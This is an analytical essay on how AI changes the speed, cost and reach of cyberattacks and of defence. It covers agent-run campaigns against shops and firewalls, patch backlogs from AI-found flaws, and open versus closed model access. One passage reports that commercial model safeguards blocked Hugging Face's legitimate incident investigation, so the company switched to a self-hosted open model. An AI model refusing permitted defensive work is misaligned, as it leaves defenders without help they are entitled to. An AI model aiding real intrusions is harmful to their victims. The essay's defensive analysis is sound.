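If software does 90% of the work 100 times faster than people, the whole job gets done about 9.2 times faster. Making the software infinitely fast would raise that only to 10 times. Keeping its speed the same but automating half of the remaining human work would raise it to almost 17 times.

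Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, cite the spying campaign of 2025 as an example of attacks at a speed "physically impossible for human teams". Anthropic's estimate that its agent did 80–90% of the work isn't enough to work out how much faster the campaign was. If that work would have taken up 80–90% of the time in a campaign run by people, the agent could have made the campaign at most five to ten times faster. But its share of the time may have been different, and the speed also depended on the people involved, who might approve the next step in a minute or leave it until the next morning.

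### How the cost of an attack divides up

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each phase contributes to the cost of an attack. The Google DeepMind researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what a Google security specialist of median skill would need to repeat 13 notorious attacks without AI. The experts estimated the days of work and the direct expenses for each phase, and the researchers converted the days into money at $500,000 a year.

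| Phase | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|
| Preparing the means of attack | 36% |
| Researching the target | 19% |
| Pursuing the final goal inside the target | 18% |
| Exploiting a flaw | 10% |
| Delivering the attack | 8% |
| Keeping remote control | 6% |
| Installing software on the target | 3% |

The speed-up formula also applies to costs. If AI made preparation 100 times cheaper, the whole attack would cost about 36% less. If it did the same for research on the target, the attack would be 2.2 times cheaper, and if it did so for everything except the final phase, 5.4 times cheaper.

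The SolarWinds spying operation of 2020, an unusual case, has a large effect on these results. Without it, the final phase accounts for 11% of the average cost instead of 17.6%, and the greatest saving possible without automating that phase rises from a factor of about 5.7 to about 9. The team chose the 13 attacks for their exceptional impact, so the cost of an ordinary fraud or website break-in may be divided quite differently among the phases.

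Rodriguez and colleagues tested an AI model on skills from the phases of an attack that take the most resources. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model from Google, 50 unpublished challenges and allowed it 30 commands for each. It solved 11 of them, but only one of the 12 hardest. They concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

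The framework is weakest at estimating how much attackers would save based on test results. The team could not tell from a solved challenge how many days of work an attacker would save, and it presented the possible savings in a colour-coded chart without amounts. The results are also outdated. Gemini did best at avoiding detection, with a success rate of 40%, and worst at exploiting flaws, with 6%. The attack systems that Google's analysts examined in 2026 were strong at exploiting flaws but easy to detect.

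### Time to exploit

In the laboratory, AI has greatly shortened the work of writing an exploit, in the fastest case to under an hour.

Time to exploit includes noticing the fix, deciding that the flaw is worth using and finding someone to attack, as well as writing the exploit. Suppose a criminal group needed 20 days in total, ten of them to write the exploit. If a model cuts those ten days to an hour, the group's first attack still comes about ten days after the fix. The system that Google found in November 2026 is important because it also watched for updates and launched the attacks.

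The field data, which mix attacks on patched flaws with zero-days, support a weaker claim than the laboratory results do. AI has made some attacks on patched flaws possible sooner, but the average speedup is unknown.

### Throughput

The campaign against online shops is the most useful for measuring throughput because its records include failures. According to Claims Journal, the agents tried more than 1,200 sites in about three weeks, or about 57 a day. They breached about 8% of them, or about five a day, and each attempt cost roughly $4.

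If the agents had worked on one site at a time, at 23 hours each, they would have attempted 22 sites in three weeks and breached about two. To attempt 1,200 in that time at the same pace, they must have been working on about 55 sites at once. If they had attempted all 1,200 one after another, they would have had to finish each in 25 minutes.

The estimate of 55 assumes that failed attempts lasted as long as successful ones, which may be wrong. If the agents gave up after an average of one hour at the sites they failed to breach, they would have needed to work on only about seven sites at once. Even then, attacking the sites one at a time would have taken 142 days instead of 21. Parallel work therefore explains the campaign's reach better than quick intrusions do.

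Attacking this many sites only works if each one needs very little human attention. Even working eight hours every day, the hacker could have spent no more than about eight minutes on each site. If each had needed an hour of human work, the hacker could have attacked only 168 sites in the same period, however fast the agents were.

Two other campaigns by single attackers allow a rough comparison.

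| Campaign | Breached | Period | Breaches per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | 17 organisations | One month | 0.6 |
| Online shops, autumn 2026 | More than 100 companies | Three weeks | 5 |
| Firewalls, early 2026 | More than 600 devices | Five weeks | 17 |

Risky Bulletin's *AI-driven hacking campaign breaches 600+ Fortinet devices* describes how a Russian-speaking attacker seeking money used commercial AI tools to breach more than 600 firewalls, which filter the traffic entering a network. Apostol's *Threat Actors Leveraged Several Commercial AI Tools to Breach 600 FortiGate Firewalls* explains that the devices were in 55 countries and were easy to get into because their control pages were open to the internet, with weak passwords and no multifactor authentication.

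The extortion campaign, which Jackson and colleagues recount from Anthropic's investigation, took much more work at each target. With an AI agent's help, the attacker entered company networks, stole sensitive data and demanded up to $500,000. The comparison suggests that attackers get through targets more slowly when each one takes more work, but three campaigns against such different targets aren't enough to establish this.

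None of these campaigns comes close to Slammer's throughput. Unlike worms, agents can adapt to each target, but doing so takes time and tokens.

### Many attempts, but not independent ones

As in the earlier retry calculation, n independent attempts, each with a chance p of working, succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At the online shops' success rate of 8% per attempt, ten attempts would give a 57% chance of at least one breach. Twenty-eight attempts would raise that chance to 90% and cost less than $120 in tokens.

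An attacker who is willing to break into any shop can come close to these odds, but one who wants a particular shop may do much worse, because an average success rate of 8% can arise in different ways. Every attempt on every shop might have an 8% chance. Or one shop in ten might have a flaw that the agents find 80% of the time, while the other nine have none that they can find. A single round of attempts would look the same in both cases, but after ten attempts on each shop, the agents would have breached 57% of the shops in the first case and only 10% in the second.

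*More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a paper on repeated attempts by language models, gives the general formula. When some problems are harder than others, the average chance of solving a problem within k attempts is

1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ],

where E stands for the average over all the problems. If many problems are very hard, the share still unsolved eventually shrinks in proportion to k^(−α), with α depending on how common the hardest ones are. With an α of 0.5, for example, quadrupling the number of attempts only halves the share that remains unsolved.

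One attempt can also make others less likely to succeed. It can alert the target's owner, and a security company that recognises the attack at one customer may be able to block it at all the others.

Shared defences have a different effect, making breaches rarer but much larger. Suppose 20 shops use the same web platform, and an attack has an 8% chance of getting past its protection at each shop. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one breach would be 81%. If the protection either holds everywhere or fails everywhere, the chance is only 8%, but a failure exposes all 20 shops. The average number of shops breached is 1.6 in both cases.

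Attempts by the same model share its blind spots, so 50 copies of one model are less varied than 50 hackers with different training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models also tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer, so adding other models may help less than expected.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often every model in a group fails on the same problem. All 67 models, from 21 providers, got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, or about 5%. If each model had independently missed half the problems, the chance of all 67 missing any given problem would have been less than one in 100 billion billion. No method of choosing among these models' answers could have got more than 95% of the problems right.

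Chen also found that comparing models two at a time underestimates how often they share failures. An estimate based on how similar each pair's errors were put the rate at about 2%, less than half of what Chen observed. Chen observed only 17 shared failures, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The effect may be quite different in hacking, where an agent can learn from a failed command and try something else. Still, an attacker can't assume a second model will find the flaw the first one missed.

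### From test scores to expected damage

The number of breaches says little about the damage they cause, and a model's test score says even less. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to bridge the gap. The team, led by the non-profit SaferAI, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors:

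expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each necessary step, because an attacker has to complete every one. The team first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, mostly from past incidents. Nine security experts then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI able to solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The problems came from two public collections, one of capture-the-flag tasks and one of real software flaws.

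The nine experts covered only ransomware against small companies. For the other eight kinds of attack, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

With the AI of late 2025, the expected damage rose in seven of the nine models, and no single factor was responsible. The four factors are multiplied together, so modest increases in each can produce a large increase in damage. Raising each by 50%, for example, makes the damage about five times as large. Errors multiply too, so if each estimate could be off by a factor of two, the result could be off by a factor of 16.

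The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest source of change in any of the nine models. The imaginary experts reasoned that attackers would lack the infrastructure for more attempts and would risk attracting the police. A year later, the campaign against online shops owed its reach mainly to the number of attempts, so the models probably gave this factor too little weight.

The imaginary experts were also a poor substitute for real ones. Both groups assessed the ransomware model, and the human experts predicted a far larger increase in damage, sometimes more than ten times as large. Claude sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable AI, which makes little sense. In two of the nine models, the expected damage fell when attackers gained access to AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly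 to the overly narrow ranges it gave for its estimates.

The team assumes in its models that attackers can use everything the AI is capable of and that defenders do not adapt. It warns against basing decisions on the exact numbers. It published them so that other experts could see exactly where they disagree.

Test scores and the risk models built on them go out of date quickly. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, rejected one of SaferAI's two test collections because the best models could already solve about 93% of it. In July 2026 they chose the AI Security Institute's 32-step range instead, partly on the grounds that no model had averaged more than 22 steps, but the best American models were by then averaging 28.5.

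Anterola and colleagues also estimated how much damage public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview could add. They calculated that its developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the additional damage below $1 billion a year. That implies about $67 billion a year with full public access. This figure depends directly on their estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. That cost could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and varying it alone moves the additional damage between $13 billion and $133 billion. They chose many of the other values themselves, as an illustration.

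*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes a small survey of security experts and skilled forecasters. When they assumed that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write the rare kind of exploit that a highly destructive worm needs, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Worms already have enormous throughput, so the added danger in this case comes from more people being able to build one.

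Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that researchers can update as evidence arrives. SaferAI's models already use them. These networks can represent connections that simple multiplication leaves out, such as more criminals taking up an attack once it becomes profitable. However, there is little data for estimating the strength of each connection.

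### Which targets become worth attacking

At the success rates observed so far, an attacker would need to make an average of $50 from each breached shop, or nearly $300 from each completed long intrusion, to cover the cost of the tokens. Many small businesses can lose that much. Programs with few users and the websites of small businesses' suppliers also become more attractive targets. Most households remain poor targets for any attack as expensive as a long intrusion.

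SaferAI's models gave similar results for ransomware. As AI improved, the estimated number of attackers targeting small companies rose, while the number targeting large ones hardly changed. The results for power stations, waterworks and similar facilities were mixed. More attackers targeted the large facilities, but the number of successful attacks grew more at the small ones.

So far, AI has extended attackers' reach mainly to less valuable targets that were unprofitable to attack with human labour. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues expected language models to do little for states, which can already pay for all the expertise they need. GPT-6 Astra has since produced working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system, which makes that prediction less certain.

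The hacker's agents still failed at about 92% of the online shops. If most of those shops had no flaw that the agents could find, running twice as many agents against them would mainly have doubled the cost. Some attackers also still do the decisive work themselves. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker whose AI agent looked for targets and started attacks without help, but the confirmed damage came from what the attacker did by hand.

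Turning access into money can also take longer than gaining it. If each breached shop required four hours of human work to bring in any money, five breaches a day would create 20 hours of work. A hacker working alone for eight hours a day could make money from only two of the five shops, and more breaches would help only if some of the new victims were worth more than the old ones.

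## Do defenders gain the same speed?

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and they often have better information because they have the source code and know how their systems should work. In 2026 they used AI to find tens of thousands of software flaws, but they have repaired them far more slowly than they have found them. Software updates also can't stop people from believing deceptive messages.

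### More effort on both sides

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the increase often helps attackers if investment is low and defenders once it is high.

In their model of software flaws, a program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

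A × (1 − D/N).

Suppose the program has 100 flaws. If each side finds ten, they will on average have one in common, which leaves the attacker with nine that the defender has missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. At 90 the number falls to nine, and at 100 it is zero.

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Rescorla (2005) doubted that finding flaws helps defenders much, since an attacker is unlikely to find the same ones. The model is consistent with this at low levels of effort, where a defender who finds ten of 100 flaws removes only a tenth of those an attacker could exploit.

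Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. Fully protecting a weak point must make attacks on it fail. With enough investment, the defender must be able to protect every weak point. At lower levels of investment, the attacker must be likely to find one that the defender has neglected. The attack as a whole must achieve something if it gets through at any weak point, and fail otherwise.

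### Testing the conditions on software

Software meets the first condition well, because a fix closes the flaw on every machine that installs it. But the model assumes that the defender fixes each flaw as soon as they find it. If defenders fix only a share f of what they find, and both sides find x flaws, the attacker can use

x × (1 − f × x/N).

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable if defenders fix all they find | If they fix half | If they fix a tenth |
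|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 47.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 81.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 90 |

The number of usable flaws starts to fall only when x passes N/(2f). If defenders fix less than half of the flaws they find, that point is beyond N, so better tools for both sides keep helping the attacker until both have found all N flaws.

It is also unclear how close anyone is to finding every flaw. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that fast testing could uncover most or all of a program's flaws, perhaps before its release, because people and computers both find flaws quickly at first and then more slowly. But a search that stops finding flaws may only have reached the limit of the model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox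 browser with Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. They show that the defender benefits when both sides find the same flaws, and they thought automated tools might make this more common. The shared blind spots that limit an attacker running many copies of one AI model would then help defenders, because similar AI models would tend to find the same flaws.

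There is a little evidence that different people find the same flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the number of duplicates on Anthropic's public list of discovered flaws rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, or 4.4% of the list. VulnCheck thinks other people find the flaws before they are fixed. It is unknown how many of those people are attackers.

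### Testing them on phishing

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing to later work, but at least two of their conditions look doubtful for phishing. Training doesn't make people immune, since about 10% of the Braunschweig staff clicked on the AI-personalised emails even after exercises and a warning. Organisations also have to keep repeating the training, because staff come and go and the messages change.

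Their model of missile defence may be a better fit. An attacker fires A missiles and the defender fires D interceptors, each of which hits its missile with probability P. A missile that gets past them hits the ship with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

A filter that stops 97% of phishing emails lets 30 in every 1,000 through. If recipients click on 10% of those, the attacker gets three clicks. Sending 10,000 emails gets the attacker 30 clicks, even though the defender also checks ten times as many messages. A second filter would stop 97% of the emails that got past the first only if the two filters' mistakes were independent, and two language models used as phishing detectors may well miss the same emails.

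CSET expects automated phishing to change little for organisations that attackers already target, especially if detection improves. It is more worried about organisations that were once too obscure to attract attackers, and suggests that sharing information about phishing campaigns would become more useful as more of these organisations are attacked.

### A search for under £1,000

Defenders can start looking for weaknesses in their own systems on a small budget. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that AISI's engineers searched the staging copy of their research platform using less than £1,000 worth of tokens for the whole project. For under £150, one model found a five-step route from an ordinary researcher's account to other users' data. The engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

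The £1,000 excludes staff time, which varied a lot between the three methods they tried. Asking a model to read the source code took the least preparation and produced the most reports of serious flaws. Many turned out to be minor, impossible to exploit or already dealt with elsewhere in the code. Only the most experienced engineers could sort them, so this method took the most staff time overall. The other two methods, an autonomous agent and a security researcher working with a model, gave more conclusive results, and both found the hidden weakness.

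The exercise also tested the platform's alarms. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, but a more advanced one detected some of the aggressive behaviour.

### Many discoveries and few repairs

In April 2026 Anthropic started a much larger search, Project Glasswing, giving Mythos Preview to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. Within weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. By July the total had reached at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities, according to company figures reported in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic surveyed only some of the partners and believes the true number is at least five times higher.

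The best data on repairs come from open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Across all levels of severity, 1,596 flaws had been reported to 281 projects by that day, and 97 had been fixed (Openwall, 2026).

By 2 November Anthropic's list had grown to 37,966 findings, with 217 marked as fixed. VulnCheck calls this "a staggering failure". The ratio of fixes to findings is too harsh a measure, though. By May, Anthropic had told maintainers about only one in fourteen of its findings, and they can't fix flaws they don't know about. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. VulnCheck has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the list marks as fixed. The recent pace is harder to excuse, since the list gained 11,813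 findings but only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November.

Some of the findings are also wrong or trivial. Independent security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 open-source flaws that the model had rated as serious. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as rated. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 34 reports from a newer scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. They rejected 19, rated six as low in severity, and have yet to assess the other nine.

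For each real flaw, someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, and write and test a fix. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to fix on average. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic has since offered $35 million in credits for its models to support open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). The company says the shortage is of human labour, so the credits will help only if the models can do more of the repair work.

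Whether defenders gain the same speed is disputed. A security expert argues on the Shostack + Friends Blog that language models aren't fit to develop software, because if they were, they would be writing fixes that work, and cites 97 fixes as evidence that they aren't. But companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, about 100 a day. These companies were repairing their own code and didn't have to persuade a volunteer to look at it, so much of the difference probably comes from who has to approve the fix. Approval still matters, because researchers at two security companies have shown that AI-written fixes can introduce new flaws.

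### From a fix to a protected machine

Attackers can work from published fixes, so every additional fix is also a risk to organisations that are slow to install it. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to the Reuters story *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Microsoft usually bundles its fixes, so customers don't have to install 1,200 of them separately, but each bundle changes more of the system and gives customers more to test.

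Old equipment adds to the delay. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that ageing computer systems are becoming outdated faster as others improve. Small organisations may have nobody responsible for installing updates. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that lag behind in security, warns that AI could produce far more attacks. That would leave a clinic that hasn't updated its computers in two years worse off, even if the makers of its software find every flaw before criminals do.

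Installing fixes quickly can also cause failures. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes a run of failures in November 2026 at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation authority and the National Security Agency, among others. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, and Clayton said installing the fixes had caused some systems to "not come back up", including at the National Security Agency. The agency itself mentioned only routine maintenance.

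That outage is the only one that an official tied directly to flaws found with AI. Microsoft traced its outage to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer and said AI was not the cause. The companies and the government saw no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. Several experts told Reuters that the rush to install fixes was probably a major factor across the outages. One of them, the co-founder of a security company, said emergency fixes now go into essential systems within hours, often without full testing.

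Suppose an untested fix has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs $100,000, and ten days of testing would cut that chance to 0.2%. Testing then saves $1,800 on average. If a breach would cost $1 million, the ten-day wait is worthwhile only if the daily chance of a breach through that flaw is below about 1 in 5,600. Waiting may be sensible when attackers need weeks to write an exploit, but when a model can write one in an afternoon, more organisations will do better to install the fix at once and accept a few outages.

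Defenders don't have to rush the fix for every flaw. A VulnCheck researcher counted 100,000 flaws published in 2026, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363. An organisation could rush the fixes for those and test the rest normally. But a flaw would get this priority only after somebody had used it, so the first victims would get no warning.

### Hugging Face's defence

Defenders can also use AI during an attack. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's monitoring software used a language model to separate real warnings from noise, and a combination of warnings revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's own AI agents then read a log of more than 17,000 events and worked out what the attackers had done in hours, which would usually take days.

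Hugging Face had first tried leading models on commercial services. Safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack material and they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in-house.

Forlini writes that GLM-5.2, an open model, helped "fend off" the agents, and others have described the case similarly. But according to Hugging Face, it switched to GLM-5.2 when it began to analyse the log, after it had detected the break-in. The case is good evidence that safeguards can hinder an investigation, but weaker evidence that an open model stopped the intruders.

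Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models.

### Who should have the strongest models?

The break-in set off a public argument about open-weight models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open AI tools for defence. Many of them had just signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed, and OpenAI and Google joined later.

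Anthropic did not sign. In a statement Anthropic published that month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that open-weight models may carry a higher risk of misuse for cyberattacks because their developers have little control over them after release. But he opposed banning American businesses from using them, reasoning that criminals are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He called instead for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

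The two sides disagree most clearly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter asserts that it does. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely and wants tests to settle it, but the example in the statement is biological weapons, where developing a defence takes years. A software maker can sometimes issue a fix within days, so the example is weak evidence about hacking. Both sides also have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Amodei acknowledges that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition. Nvidia sells the chips on which open models run.

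Restrictions on closed models have also drawn objections. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nearly 150 security leaders called on it to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). In their letter, quoted in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), they complained that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders".

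As a compromise, Anthropic has since October offered three levels of access to security professionals it has vetted. In a test with 50 simulated attack tasks on Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked every task for ordinary users and 46 for those with the basic defensive level. They blocked none for professionals with permission to carry out authorised attacks, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as without safeguards. The basic level is meant to cover incident response, but the test doesn't show whether that level would have let Hugging Face's log through.

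Vetting favours organisations that apply before they are attacked, and small ones seldom do. It could still give defenders as a group a head start. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months, and defenders with early access could use that time to find and fix flaws before comparable open-weight models let anyone search for them without restrictions. Open-source projects have made only 15 recorded fixes in eight weeks, so they are wasting most of that time.

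### Ordinary precautions

Anthropic describes its advice to defenders as "not new". Software makers should release fixes sooner and make them easy to install, and organisations should spend less time testing and installing them. Anthropic also recommends standard measures from NIST and the NCSC that help even when a fix arrives too late: secure default settings, multifactor authentication and detailed logs.

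The evidence for these measures comes mostly from incidents and small exercises. Few experiments have tested the same AI attacker against a system with and without each measure. The case for installing updates promptly is fairly direct. The automated system that Google found in November worked from published fixes, so it could not have used the flaws they repaired against anyone who had already installed them.

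Secure settings and multifactor authentication would have stopped much of the campaign against 600 poorly protected firewalls. Multifactor authentication also limits the damage from phishing, although the exploit that Google described in May could bypass it in one program. Irregular's and OpenAI's results with GPT-6 Astra conflict for hardened systems.

Hugging Face used logs to reconstruct the break-in, but logs can help stop an intruder only if someone reads the warnings in time. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes, any day of the week.
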